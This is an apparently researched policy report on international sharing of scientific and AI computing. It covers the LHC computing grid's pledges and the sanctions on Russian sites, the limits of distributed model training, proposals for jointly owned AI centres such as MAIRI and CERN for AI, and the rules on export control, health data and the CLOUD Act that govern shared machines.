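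For 2027, the group's draft report left the ATLAS and LHCb requests unchanged but proposed cuts of around 10 petabytes, mostly in disk space, for CMS and ALICE, according to WLCG. At the April 2026 board meeting, the group also asked the experiments to speed up their simulations, watch for failed jobs that waste processor time and manage unused data on disk better, according to KEK's *第62回 LHC RRB 報告* (2026). Countries had until 14 September to enter their pledges. This scrutiny is useful because the experiments don't pay for the machines and have a strong incentive to ask for a lot.

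The partners also need a common unit of computing work, since a new processor core does more than an old one. They use HEPScore23, a test made from seven typical physics programs. A recent core scores about 10. Governments swapping time on Isambard-AI and Dawn would need a similar unit for GPUs, and the physicists are already building a GPU version of the test.

### Pledged and delivered

CIEMAT's *Grid Computing for LHC*, from a Spanish research centre, gives the figures for sites and storage below, and Crépé-Renaudin gives those for processors.

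| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Countries | 42 |
| Sites | 167 |
| Processor cores pledged | About 920,000 |
| Processor cores in use | About 1.5 million |
| Disk | About 1.4 million terabytes |
| Tape | About 2.9 million terabytes |

Other counts of the sites range from "140+" to "170+", probably because they include different kinds of site.

The physicists use over 60% more processors than countries have pledged. This doesn't prove that every country keeps its promise, because the total includes spare capacity that nobody pledged and local clusters outside the grid's rules. But British sites were delivering more than they had pledged to ATLAS, according to GridPP's minutes (*GriddPP PMB Meeting 928*), and WLCG (2023) reports that sites were generally available for more of the time than the memorandum requires.

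One likely reason governments keep these unenforceable pledges is that their own physicists need the results. Each pledge is also a number, so the other funding agencies can check whether it was met, which they could not do with a promise to "explore" sharing.

The grid has depended on hardware getting cheaper. Funding agencies kept their budgets flat and expected the same money to buy about 15% more capacity each year. In 2025 the partners lowered that assumption to 10% for processors and tape and 5% for disk. Prices then jumped as AI companies bought up hardware, with memory prices roughly tripling or quadrupling from the end of 2025. The increases are described as an "existential threat" to the flat budget in French notes from a spring 2026 workshop, published by IN2P3 (2026).

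Estimates from 2022 suggested that the upgraded collider would need about ten times as much computing. At 10% growth a year, capacity would take 24 years to increase that much, so the physicists are relying heavily on better software. A G7 pool of GPUs would face the same problem if governments pledged fixed sums, since how much computing they buy could change sharply between the pledge and the purchase.

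### What control means when everyone owns a piece

Each country can reduce its pledge or switch off its machines, and CERN cannot stop it. At the April 2026 board meeting, funding agencies heard that Britain's budget would stay roughly level for the next few years, but that its finances were difficult and a panel would review the position in 2027. The experiments can survive a cut by one country because there are copies of the data elsewhere. Long-term copies stay at CERN and the Tier-1 centres, so the experiments can tolerate losing the extra copies they put on commercial clouds.

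Removing a partner is harder, as CERN found after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The EU sanctioned two Russian institutes with grid sites, ITEP and IHEP. EGI, which runs shared services for European sites, planned to remove them from its central register from 1 February 2023, according to *EGI Federation response to 6th sanction package* (Ferrari, 2022). The experiments' software would no longer find the sites, and EGI would stop monitoring them, recording their work or answering their requests for help. EGI had already suspended ITEP for security reasons. The plan did not include revoking the staff's roles, and the computers would stay in Russia under Russian control.

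In December 2023, CERN's governing council decided not to renew its cooperation agreement with Russia, which expired on 30 November 2024, according to CERN (2023). Russian institutes therefore had almost a year's notice. When the agreement expired, the grid memorandum ended too, and Russia's sites left the grid, including the Kurchatov Institute, which WLCG (2024) had listed as a Tier-1 centre.

Even then, the grid's managers said they could not forbid the experiments from using Russian machines informally, because the experiments choose their own unpledged resources. They strongly discouraged it because it went against the spirit of the council's decision, according to WLCG.

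One large centre in Russia, the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna, near Moscow, stayed in the grid. JINR is an international organisation with its own agreement with CERN. Meduza (2024) reports that 13 of CERN's 23 member states voted in June 2024 to end that agreement, short of the two-thirds needed. JINR provides about 19,000 cores and a tenth of what CMS needs from its Tier-1 centres, according to WLCG (2025). Losing it would have left a significant gap in computing capacity. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist on ATLAS, objected in Physics Today that JINR works with at least 78 Russian institutes under sanctions, and that Russia provides nearly 80% of JINR's budget.

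Eighteen months later, network operators did part of what the council had declined to do. When the EU withdrew an exemption from its sanctions, the European research networks GÉANT and NORDUnet closed their links with Russian networks on 1 December 2025. According to WLCG, this made it harder for European sites to reach JINR's machines, although JINR kept its direct line to CERN and the American network ESnet stayed connected. CERN could have passed European traffic along its direct line to JINR but asked its lawyers first. WLCG reports that in March 2026 there was still no news and the grid was running unchanged. The agreement with JINR runs until January 2030.

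A G7 pool would have the same weakness. Even if Canada and Japan agreed fully on how to share data, they could lose access if a third country's sanctions forced a network to disconnect one of them.

### Why training a large model is different

Physicists can process each collision separately. If they split a million collisions into 1,000 jobs and one site fails, they can rerun its jobs elsewhere without affecting the others. By contrast, the chips training a large AI model have to keep exchanging results.

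Suppose Britain and Canada train a model with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Each country has a full copy of the model and half the data. After every training step the two sites have to combine their adjustments, one for each parameter. At two bytes each, that is 140 gigabytes. The grid's main links carry 100 gigabits a second, so the exchange takes at least 11 seconds:

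140 gigabytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 100 gigabits per second ≈ 11 seconds

If the calculation itself takes five seconds, the chips are idle more than two-thirds of the time. A supercomputer avoids this by connecting its chips with thousands of fast links that work simultaneously.

Faster cables would help with that problem but would not remove the delay caused by distance. If one copy of the model is too big for either site, engineers have to split it between the two, and the most tightly linked designs need hundreds of exchanges per step. Light takes about 28 milliseconds to travel through 5,500 kilometres of fibre, roughly the distance from Bristol to Toronto. Three hundred exchanges, one after another, would add more than eight seconds to each step.

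Sites can partly solve this problem by each training their own copy of the model for, say, 500 steps before combining the results, much as the hospitals in Toronto and Tokyo would. They then wait only 11 seconds after about 40 minutes of work. But the copies diverge between combinations, which can make the final model worse, and fast sites have to wait for slow ones. Each site also needs enough chips to train the whole model. The method could work for two or three centres the size of JUPITER, but not for 167 sites that are mostly far smaller.

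The grid is also short of GPUs. No LHC experiment was ready to request or accept pledges of GPUs in April 2026, according to Smirnova (2026). At the grid's management board meeting in December 2025, one computing coordinator asked what would happen if a site had the data but no GPUs to process it. A recent workshop on new hardware had not explicitly discussed this problem. Supercomputers have GPUs, and some countries may want to pledge time on them, but many of these machines restrict outside operators and network connections in ways that hinder the grid's use of them.

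### What would suit a grid

Testing a finished model suits a grid much better. Governments could send a 70-billion-parameter model to 20 sites once, which would take about 11 seconds per copy over a fast link. A single server with four H100s can hold it. Each site would then run a different set of test questions and send back only the answers. Even Portugal's Deucalion, with 132 older GPUs, could do a useful share of the work.

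Preparing training data is also easy to split between sites. Each site can filter, translate or label its own batch of documents independently, although finding duplicates requires some comparison between batches. Much of this work runs on ordinary processors, so Fugaku and Cirrus could contribute even though they have no GPUs. Researchers comparing 50 small models with different settings can also train one at each of 50 sites.

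In October 2026, CERN and the French company Mistral agreed to develop Flare, an AI model trained on billions of simulated collisions, according to CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*. CERN may soon combine the grid, which is well suited to producing the simulations, with a single large machine, where training would be easier. The partners have not announced a budget or timetable.

Data would be a bigger obstacle for many AI projects than it is for particle physics. Collision records contain no personal data or trade secrets, so physicists can keep copies wherever there is room. A hospital could hardly let scheduling software decide which country its patient records go to. An earlier grid project did host biomedical research, but its statistical work used anonymised data.

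The physicists also work towards shared goals. ATLAS has 6,014 active members at 176 institutions in 40 countries, and they share the data and publish together. Japan's machines therefore help Japanese physicists even when they are running a Canadian's job. AI researchers mostly work on separate projects and often compete, so a government lending GPUs to foreign researchers would reasonably ask what it gets back. A shared pool would be easier to defend if it served one programme that all its funders wanted, such as safety tests of new models or a shared climate model.

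## Proposals for a jointly owned AI computing centre

A grid of national machines can't train a very large model, so several groups have proposed putting the chips in one or a few places, under the joint control of the governments that pay for them. No such centre exists yet.

Two of the plans have detailed rules. The first is the Multilateral AI Research Institute (MAIRI), which the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended in *A Favorable International Technology Order* (2021), part of a report to the US president and Congress. *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* (Zhang, Lawrence et al., 2022), by a Stanford group, worked out how MAIRI could run. The second is "CERN for AI", from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki et al., 2024) estimated its cost, and *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki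 et al., 2025) added the rules for governing it.

| | MAIRI | CERN for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Members | The US and a few allies; the possible founders include every other G7 country | EU and European Economic Area countries, Britain, Switzerland and Canada |
| Cost | $12.15 million a year from the US, plus members' contributions | €30–35 billion over the first three years |
| Location | A US university | One research hub and one to five computing sites |
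| Voting | A board of member governments, with a chair chosen by the US | A board of member governments, whose votes depend partly on what they invest |
| Users | Researchers from member countries, after background checks | In-house staff for sensitive work, outside partners for the rest |
| Results | Unclassified research, with a commitment to open data | Open models at first, with tighter limits as they become more dangerous |

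### The American institute

MAIRI would have had very little computing power. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Funding Recommendation Table* allotted $10 million of the $12.15 million a year to research and staff, and only $2 million to infrastructure. At 2026 rental prices, $2 million pays for about a million GPU hours, the same as one large award on Isambard-AI. The commission wanted another $11.3 million for a "trusted learning cloud" that allies could share, but that sum also had to cover data storage and research grants.

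The Stanford group thought researchers could start on commercial cloud services and build their own machines later. Other members would contribute money, hardware, datasets or staff according to their means. Their governments would set broad priorities together, but an independent academic committee would choose the projects, making it harder for a minister to steer computing time towards a favourite laboratory.

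The founding agreement is probably the most useful part of the design. In it, members would settle the rules on privacy, data sharing and inventions once, before any project began. The 11 US–Japanese teams in the Genesis Mission had no such rules when their governments announced the partnership.

MAIRI's safeguards focus more on people and equipment than on dangerous models. Researchers would disclose their outside ties, take security training and use approved computers. Keeping the work unclassified would let foreigners take part without American security clearances, but it would rule out some research on the most dangerous capabilities.

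MAIRI does not appear to have opened. In February 2026 four US senators introduced a bill that provides for a coalition with allies on joint research and standards, according to MeriTalk. An earlier version passed a Senate committee in 2024. The US government has pledged about $100 million a year to its partnership with Japan alone, eight times MAIRI's proposed budget.

### A CERN for AI

The European plan is for a machine that could compete with those of the leading companies. Juijn and colleagues proposed using 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each with two GPUs. They estimated the cost at €31.5 billion over three years: €13 billion for the chips, €5 billion for the links between them, €6.5 billion for buildings and cooling, €4.5 billion for 3,000 staff, and €2.5 billion for energy and other running costs.

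The proposal limits the centre to five computing sites to keep the links between chips fast. By its calculations, even a fifth of the superchips could train a model as large as those the top companies were developing in 2024.

Petropoulos and colleagues would give each member country one seat on the board. Major decisions would need a large majority of the weighted votes, and the founders would negotiate the exact threshold. The board would appoint an executive director and decide on strategy, but stay out of daily operations. It could suspend a member's votes, restrict its access or expel it if, for example, the member passed technology to outsiders.

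Under the plan, the centre would publish its early models for anyone to use. Once models became too risky to publish, for instance because they could help someone attack computer networks, only approved companies could license them. The centre would keep the most dangerous models on its own machines and let customers use them through a controlled service. A safety framework would set the risk thresholds in advance, and two boards of independent experts would advise the governments and audit the centre.

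Only full members could access the most sensitive work. Countries that paid less could join as partial members, which would let them use the safer models but not vote. They would have about as much control over the most advanced models as America's allies had over Mythos 5 in June 2026.

Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, called in 2024 for a European AI research council modelled on CERN. The Commission has since put most of its effort into AI gigafactories. At full size, the seven gigafactories together would have more chips than the 400,000 GPUs in the CERN for AI plan, but private consortia would control about two-thirds of the computing time.

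Supporters of a public centre are not satisfied. Pataki and Reddel warn in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that catching up will cost more the longer Europe waits. *The European Commission is playing with words*, a Science|Business article that calls for a single European research centre, makes the same complaint.

### Plans for middle powers

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", mid-sized economies that could build leading models together without the United States or China. By the paper's figures, the six G7 countries other than the United States together had the equivalent of 79,000 H100 chips in October 2025, compared with 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States.

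The case for pooling in these proposals depends on the cost of training a model, which is the same however many countries use it. If a model costs $1.2 billion to train, six countries can split the cost and pay $200 million each. The cost of running the model grows with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own use.

The partnership could begin with the gigafactories and European public machines such as JUPITER. It might rent computing at first, but it should move to machines that its members own and house. Abecassis and colleagues warned that foreign companies could restrict or withdraw their models at any time. Seven months later, the US government forced Anthropic to do so. Abecassis and colleagues also expect governments to stop companies from publishing the most capable models openly, so relying on free models might not work for long.

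Their cost projections now look too low. They expected the leading computing cluster to cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028. New Carlisle had cost about $35 billion by 2026, although that sum probably covers more than the hardware in their projection.

Other plans differ mainly in size and in whether they include the United States. Taylor and Tan suggest in *AI Multilateralism* that a small coalition could build jointly owned computing, data and models within 36 months, starting with pilots in areas such as green energy trade and monitoring for biological threats. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the United States lead an allied partnership with private companies to pool money for the largest training clusters. This would bring in the country with most of the hardware and expertise but leave the other members exposed to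 US government decisions.

Governments have so far preferred to follow the American lead. Brookings reports that 24 signatories, including Japan and the EU, have joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains. France at first opposed the EU's participation. Brookings sees joining an American framework as the default for middle powers without one of their own. Chatham House describes a more deliberate version, in which a country commits to one superpower in return for guaranteed access and lower costs.

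### What six countries could buy

Based on New Carlisle, computing capacity in 2026 cost roughly $50,000 per H100 equivalent, including a share of the site's cost. The total was $35 billion for the equivalent of 700,000 H100s.

If Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan each contributed $1 billion, they could buy the equivalent of 120,000 H100s. That is nearly three times what their main public machines have now, and enough to train Grok 4 in about 12 weeks. To match New Carlisle, they would have to pay much more. The table splits the $35 billion equally and then by GDP, using rounded figures for 2025:

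| Country | GDP | Equal share | Share by GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | $5.0 trillion | $5.8 billion | $8.1 billion |
| Japan | $4.3 trillion | $5.8 billion | $7.0 billion |
| Britain | $4.0 trillion | $5.8 billion | $6.5 billion |
| France | $3.4 trillion | $5.8 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Italy | $2.5 trillion | $5.8 billion | $4.1 billion |
| Canada | $2.3 trillion | $5.8 billion | $3.7 billion |

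The GDP-based split would cost every country about 0.16% of one year's GDP. Under an equal split, Canada would pay 0.25% and Germany 0.12%, so Canada would have good reason to object. Even under the GDP-based split, Canada's share is nearly six times what it is offering the builder of its national supercomputer. If votes were proportional to these GDP-based contributions, Germany would have 23% of them and Canada 11%.

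Priced at the same rate as Amazon's New Carlisle data centre, the hardware and buildings for CERN for AI would cost about $50 billion, nearly twice the 2024 estimate. Even that is probably too low, because Amazon designs its own chips, while governments would have to buy theirs from a supplier that makes a profit on them.

The members would also have to keep paying after the centre was built. Petropoulos and colleagues put the average life of AI chips at four years. In their plan, chips and the links between them make up nearly three-quarters of the initial investment. If the share is the same at a site like New Carlisle, replacing the chips and links every four years would cost about $6.4 billion a year, or just over $1 billion for each of the six countries, not including electricity and staff.

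### Would joint ownership work?

The argument about scale is sound. None of the six is likely to spend $35 billion on one public machine, but together they could afford it if they made it a priority. It is less clear whether they could agree on how to run it and keep it going.

Supporters also expect joint ownership to last longer than a memorandum. Members of the original CERN commit to at least seven years of funding, according to Petropoulos and colleagues, whereas the US government suspended its technology deal with Britain after three months. But neither detailed plan relies on a new treaty like CERN's. MAIRI would depend, at least at first, on money from the US Congress. Petropoulos and colleagues rejected a treaty organisation because it would take years to set up, and instead chose an EU joint undertaking like EuroHPC, which countries can leave with six months' notice.

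Governments may not gain much speed from a joint centre either. Petropoulos and colleagues point out that EuroHPC was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it, but this was only the organisation. Its JUPITER supercomputer opened 39 months after EuroHPC chose the host. If a joint centre ordered its chips at the start of such a delay, most of their useful life would be over before anyone used them. Ordering late, as EuroHPC does, avoids the worst of this. Juijn and colleagues would also hire someone from a large technology company to build the sites, which should help with construction but wouldn't make governments agree any faster. Zhang and colleagues recommend starting with only a few countries to make agreement easier.

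The location could be the hardest thing to negotiate. The American plan avoids the question by putting MAIRI in the United States from the beginning, which other governments might accept for a small institute but would be unlikely to accept for a machine that cost them billions. The European planners would spread research programmes across the members, so that countries without a computing site still got jobs and funding. Petropoulos and colleagues want Britain and Canada as equal partners, but EuroHPC's current rules don't let either country host a machine or vote on where it goes, so the EU would have to write different rules for the new centre.

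A public centre could also hurt its members' companies. If it published a strong model for free, France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere would face a competitor that their governments had paid for. Petropoulos and colleagues reply that the centre should do the research and license its models to companies, which would sell the products. They would give businesses an advisory role but no control. This avoids competition until the third stage of their release plan, when the centre itself would sell access to its most capable models, which could well be the ones that customers want most.

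The proposals only partly address dependence on American chips. CERN for AI includes research on new hardware, but its budget is for Nvidia's products or an equivalent. Abecassis and colleagues argue that the members shouldn't try to end every dependence at once, and that having a leading model would give them bargaining power. That is reasonable once they have the model, but until then the United States could block exports of the chips they need to train it.

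A centre with enough chips might still not produce a leading model. Leicht, in *The Moonshot*, doubts that middle powers are set up to compete at the frontier at all. Abecassis and colleagues cite DeepSeek and Mistral as evidence that clever design can partly make up for a smaller budget. They also note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. Persuading these researchers to move would take high salaries as well as chips.

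Juijn and colleagues have a more modest aim. They would divide the computing power among three to ten research programmes rather than try to beat American companies at their own methods. The programmes would cover work those companies neglect, such as working out what happens inside a model or proving that it stays within set limits. This seems a better use of public money, because the members could publish the safety research and rent out the spare chips even if no programme produced a rival to the best commercial models.

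## Security rules and legal control over shared machines and data

Governments can promise a foreign scientist computing time, but the scientist still needs a login, permission to use the data and a machine with lawfully exported chips. Separate authorities control each of these, and many of these authorities are not part of the agreement to share the machine. A jointly owned centre would have the same problem because it would have to follow its host country's laws.

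### Who gets a login

EuroHPC decides eligibility by where applicants live or work, but the centre that runs the machine does its own checks, which can include nationality. German and EU law treats supercomputers as dual-use goods, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. *Export control and HPC* (2024), from the Bavarian university FAU, explains that export control can therefore apply to using a supercomputer as well as to shipping one abroad.

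GWDG's *Export Control* describes how the computing centre in Göttingen decides how much access each user gets. Each user states a home country, and the project leader classifies the project as civil, dual-use or military. Dual-use here means research that somebody could directly misuse to cause serious harm. Users from countries without an embargo get normal access. Users from embargoed countries get limited access to civil projects and no access to military ones. They need consent from BAFA, the German export control office, to join a dual-use project. If the project leader comes from an embargoed country, the restrictions apply to the whole team.

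Other German centres interpret the same law differently. At the Leibniz centre near Munich (LRZ), project managers sign a declaration and users click to accept one, according to LRZ's *Compliance with German Export Control Regulations*. Users affirm either that they are not citizens of a country under an arms embargo or that their results have no military use. Ruhr-University Bochum requires a BAFA permit for citizens of restricted countries, even for civil research. An Iranian chemist doing purely civil research would therefore need a federal permit in Bochum but could get an account near Munich by accepting the declaration. The University of Münster requires users to promise not to send their data to Iran, North Korea or Russia.

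These checks rely heavily on people describing themselves truthfully. *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking* (Wood, 2025) describes a stronger identity check that EuroHPC is developing, which would give each user one digital identity across all its machines. It would draw on official EU identity systems, which Canadians don't have. Canada and the EU have signed a memorandum on digital identity and are considering recognising each other's systems, OKDIARIO reports.

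### When partners disagree about a user

Governments also have research security policies, which are meant to stop foreign states from acquiring sensitive research through theft, pressure or hidden funding. They look for different warning signs:

| | Main check | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Applicants for federal research money disclose foreign jobs and funding; national laboratories vet foreign users | Outside ties, plus nationality at the laboratories |
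| Britain | Many foreign researchers need a certificate before they can work on sensitive subjects in the country | Nationality and subject; EU, US, Canadian and Japanese citizens are exempt |
| Canada | Since 2024, federal funders refuse grants for sensitive research if a team member has ties to a listed institution | Affiliation and subject |
| Japan | Since 2022, sharing controlled technology can require a licence even if the recipient lives in Japan | Whether a foreign government has strong influence over the recipient |
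| EU | A 2024 recommendation leaves the rules to member states and institutions | Case-by-case risk, without a list of countries |

Britain's certificate is part of its immigration system, so it doesn't cover people who log in to British machines from abroad. The computing centre and the project leader have to catch any problems themselves. Jetstream2, a US research cloud, likewise tells scientists to consult their own institution's export control office about work with restricted countries.

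Suppose an Iranian citizen has permanent residence in Canada, works at the University of Toronto and has no ties to a listed institution. Canadian funders would not object. American export rules go by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so they would treat this scientist as Canadian. A national laboratory could still refuse the scientist an account. Göttingen records citizenship and would limit the scientist's access to a civil project.

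Conversely, a Toronto team could lose its federal grant for sensitive AI research if a member with Canadian citizenship held a second post at a listed Chinese university. Göttingen's check on home countries would not detect that post.

Usually the simplest solution is to leave the person off the foreign account and have them work on the results at home, if the rules on those results allow it. This is unfair to somebody who has done nothing wrong, and the project can lose its best programmer. It would help if governments accepted each other's security checks, but that is hard to negotiate. In their 2025 technology deal, published by the White House, Britain and the United States acknowledged each other's "mature approaches to research security" and agreed to exchange good practice, but did not agree to accept each other's decisions about people.

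### When health data can cross a border

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows hospitals in Stockholm and Cologne to share patient records for research if they have a legal basis and follow national health laws. The hospitals must meet a further requirement to send the records outside the European Economic Area. This is easiest when the destination country has an adequacy decision, which is a finding by the European Commission that the country protects personal data about as well as the EU does.

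All four G7 members outside the EU have one, but most of the decisions leave out institutions that do research:

| Country | What the EU's decision covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Public and private bodies, until the end of 2031 | Little that matters for research |
| Japan | Businesses | Public bodies and, as adopted in 2019, universities' academic research |
| Canada | Commercial organisations under the federal privacy law | Most universities and public hospitals |
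| United States | Companies that sign up to a privacy framework | Government laboratories and most universities |

The EU's 2001 decision allowing personal data transfers to Canada is still valid, according to *Opinion 26/2025* (2025) from the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. The decision covers only recipients subject to Canada's federal privacy law, and Canadian universities mostly come under provincial laws instead. Under the transfer rules alone, a Toronto start-up could therefore receive European patient records more easily than the University of Toronto could.

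The university would normally have to sign standard contract terms approved by the European Commission, promising to protect the records to European standards. Both sides would check whether Canadian authorities could override that promise. The same requirements would generally apply if the records stayed in Europe, because European regulators generally treat reading them on a screen in Toronto as a transfer too.

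### What the EU–Canada digital trade agreement adds

The EU and Canada concluded negotiations on a digital trade agreement on 30 October 2026, the day Canada joined EuroHPC. The agreement should stop either side from imposing unjustified restrictions on business data. Unlike the memoranda on computing, it contains binding obligations, according to InfoCom's *Ψηφιακό εμπόριο* (2026).

The agreement probably won't help the University of Toronto get patient records. The Commission's proposed instructions, which the European Data Protection Supervisor quotes, told negotiators to get rules on data flows "while neither negotiating nor affecting" EU protection of personal data. The supervisor asked why Canada needed new rules on data flows when it already had an adequacy decision. He also wanted the instructions to state clearly that EU countries could still require organisations to store personal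 data in Europe when they had good reason. A 2025 EU law already lets countries do this with health records used to treat patients.

The agreement could matter more for companies' use of computers. The EU's similar agreement with Singapore prohibits rules that make businesses process data on domestic machines, according to CADE's *EU and Singapore conclude Digital Trade Agreement with strong data transfer rules*. If the agreement with Canada includes the same clause, Canada could find it harder to make private companies use Canadian data centres. It could probably still set conditions for its own supercomputer, because trade agreements usually treat government purchasing separately.

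Negotiators also discussed a ban on forcing companies to hand over source code, which Digital Watch's *EU and Canada begin negotiations on a digital trade agreement* lists among the aims. *EU, Canada aiming to conclude digital trade agreement by Oct 29-30 summit* (Kroet, 2026) reports that source code and a Canadian request for special rules on financial data were still unresolved in August. How the two sides settled these issues isn't public. OKDIARIO reports that the full text is unpublished and that no signing date has been set. The agreement still needs legal review and translation into every EU language before the Council and the European Parliament consider it.

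### Using data without taking a copy

In a secure processing environment, the organisation that holds the data first removes names and other direct identifiers. Approved researchers then log in to a closed system with no internet access and no way to copy files out. They run their analysis there, and staff inspect the results before releasing them.

From March 2029, EU law will make this the standard way to use many kinds of health data for research. Researchers will apply to a national body for a permit and be able to download only results that contain no personal data.

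Staff can easily inspect a table of average blood pressures, but a trained AI model is much harder to inspect because nobody can read billions of parameters and tell whether they contain a patient's history. In December 2024, the EU's data protection authorities said that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. To test a model, staff would have to attack it, for example by prompting it to complete real records and checking whether it gets private details right. If the model reveals private details, staff can keep it inside the closed system and let researchers send it questions.

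Few supercomputers keep sensitive projects separate by default, because hundreds of teams share the same storage and network. A centre has to isolate part of the machine for them, which can leave chips idle between projects. According to Wood, EuroHPC plans to keep different users' work apart in a secure environment.

### When the CLOUD Act applies

Investigators who want evidence stored abroad traditionally ask the other country's government, which can take months. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 gives American authorities a faster way by requiring communications and cloud companies under US jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever it is stored. Congress passed the law after Microsoft refused to give investigators emails that it kept in Ireland.

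Investigators need a warrant or another legal order to get data from European databases, and a company can challenge an order in court. American intelligence agencies have separate powers to demand foreigners' data from US providers.

The CLOUD Act should not normally reach patient records on JUPITER, which EuroHPC owns and Forschungszentrum Jülich, a German research centre, runs. Making the chips doesn't give Nvidia control of the data. The Act can reach a backup that the team keeps with Amazon, even in Frankfurt. It is less clear whether the Act applies when an American contractor maintains a machine and can open users' files. It could also apply to data at an AI gigafactory if an American member of the consortium ran the storage.

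Data on Frontier or Aurora is already in the United States, so American courts don't need the CLOUD Act to reach it.

Encryption helps if only the research team has the key, because Amazon could then hand over only scrambled files. It protects stored data better than data in use, since a computer normally has to decrypt records to train a model on them.

Other governments have similar powers. Since August 2026, EU investigators have been able to order service providers active in the EU to produce data held elsewhere. Under an agreement in force since 2022, British and American investigators can seek data directly from providers in the other country. A G7 government that objects to the American law therefore has to explain how its own law differs.

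### American chips in allied countries

Other G7 countries generally don't need a US licence to buy advanced AI chips. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), the licence requirement covered about 40 countries until November 2026, when the US government added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

The same rule, which took effect on 19 November, also restricts remote use. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives companies from China or certain other countries more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the US government's measure of chip power. That equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or roughly 3% of JUPITER.

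The rule covers data centres anywhere in the world, including in allied countries. It can also apply to chips already installed, because the Commerce Department treats a change to a prohibited use as a new transfer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Suppliers must find out how a data centre checks its customers and who owns them. If the centre won't provide enough information, the department presumes the supplier knew about the prohibited use.

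A Canadian university using a German machine is not a restricted customer, but it could fall under the rule if it were training a model for a Chinese company, because the rule also covers work done on such a company's behalf, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Sites that operate as a single pooled resource count together towards the limit, so if G7 countries linked their supercomputers closely enough, they would have to track restricted users across all of them.

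The rule's legal basis is uncertain. The department used to advise that providing computing power was not an export, and it supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access. Congress hasn't passed the bill, as WilmerHale points out, so a data centre operator might have a reasonable case against the rule in court.

Policy also changes quickly. In January 2026 the department had replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for some chip exports to China (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The November rule lets the department notify a single company that it needs a licence to send particular items to particular customers. The US government could use such a notice to stop a shipment to one allied laboratory without changing the rules for a whole country.

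### Before a large training run

Peer review at public computing centres mostly covers scientific merit and efficiency. EuroHPC JU says its governing board then approves the proposals selected for Extreme Scale awards. Centres also have rules against misuse. Bulgaria's Discoverer, for example, restricts commercial work to civilian uses. Göttingen's question about dual-use research is closer to a safety review, but project leaders answer it themselves, and it concerns the research as a whole rather than tests of the finished model.

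The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and protect the model from theft. Models built only for scientific research are exempt until someone puts them on the market.

A training run on a public machine can reach the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. At 40% utilisation, this would take about 7 million GPU hours, less than 7% of what EuroHPC can award on JUPITER in a year. UKRI already releases some awards in stages to check that a project works. Other centres could do the same for their largest training runs and require a safety test before each new stage.

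A model's parameters, or weights, are the part worth stealing. According to EuroHPC JU, EuroHPC's users generally agree to acknowledge the machine in their papers, help publicise the work and submit a report. These commitments don't give the weights to EuroHPC or the host. The team's institutions will usually own them, but a hospital that supplied the data may expect a share, so the partners should settle ownership by contract before training starts.

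To protect model weights, the computing centre secures the machine, and users must secure their own laptops and passwords. The Italian centre CINECA (2024) requires users to run up-to-date antivirus software on every computer they connect from. In France, CEA's *TGCC User Policy* (2025) allows the operator to ban anyone who breaks its rules.

In May 2020 attackers used stolen logins to break into supercomputers in several European countries, and centres including Edinburgh and Jülich took machines offline. A single EuroHPC identity would make it easier to lock a thief out of every machine at once, but a thief who stole one could get into more machines.

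Centres can also limit how fast data leaves. Stealing the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model would take 11 seconds over a fast research link but 31 hours at 10 megabits a second, giving staff much more time to notice. The limit would also slow down honest users transferring large results, so it makes most sense for sensitive projects.

The November rule removed a US control on exporting the weights of the most powerful closed models, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The US government had never enforced that control. But the Anthropic dispute in June showed that the government could still restrict a particular model without it.

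### A Canadian team on a German machine

Suppose a University of Toronto team wants to train a model to detect early heart disease using scans and records from hospitals in Germany and Sweden. It needs 3 million GPU hours on JUPITER, or about 4,000 chips running for a month. This much computing is less than half the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk but more than five times the American limit for restricted customers. The American limit matters only if such a customer is behind the project.

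Once the hospitals and their ethics committees approve the study and EuroHPC awards the computing time, the patient records can go to Jülich without leaving the EU. The Canadians could view them from Toronto only after signing the standard contract terms, so it would be simpler for a German university to hold the data and run the training. The Canadians would write the code, test it on made-up patient records and see only the error rates. This would slow the work, because some bugs appear only with real records.

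After training, the German partner tests whether the model reveals anything about individual patients. If the model passes, its weights can go to Toronto. They would probably not need an export licence, and even if they did, the EU has a general authorisation for sending most dual-use goods to Canada.

These authorities could stop the project, or at least the Canadian part of it:

| Authority | How it could intervene |
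|---|---|
| University of Toronto | Refuse ethics approval or refuse to sign the contracts |
| Canadian research funders | Refuse a grant because of a team member's affiliations |
| Canadian government | Leave EuroHPC or stop paying for Horizon Europe |
| Hospitals in Germany and Sweden | Refuse to supply the records or withdraw them |
| Ethics committees and, from 2029, health data bodies | Refuse approval or a permit |
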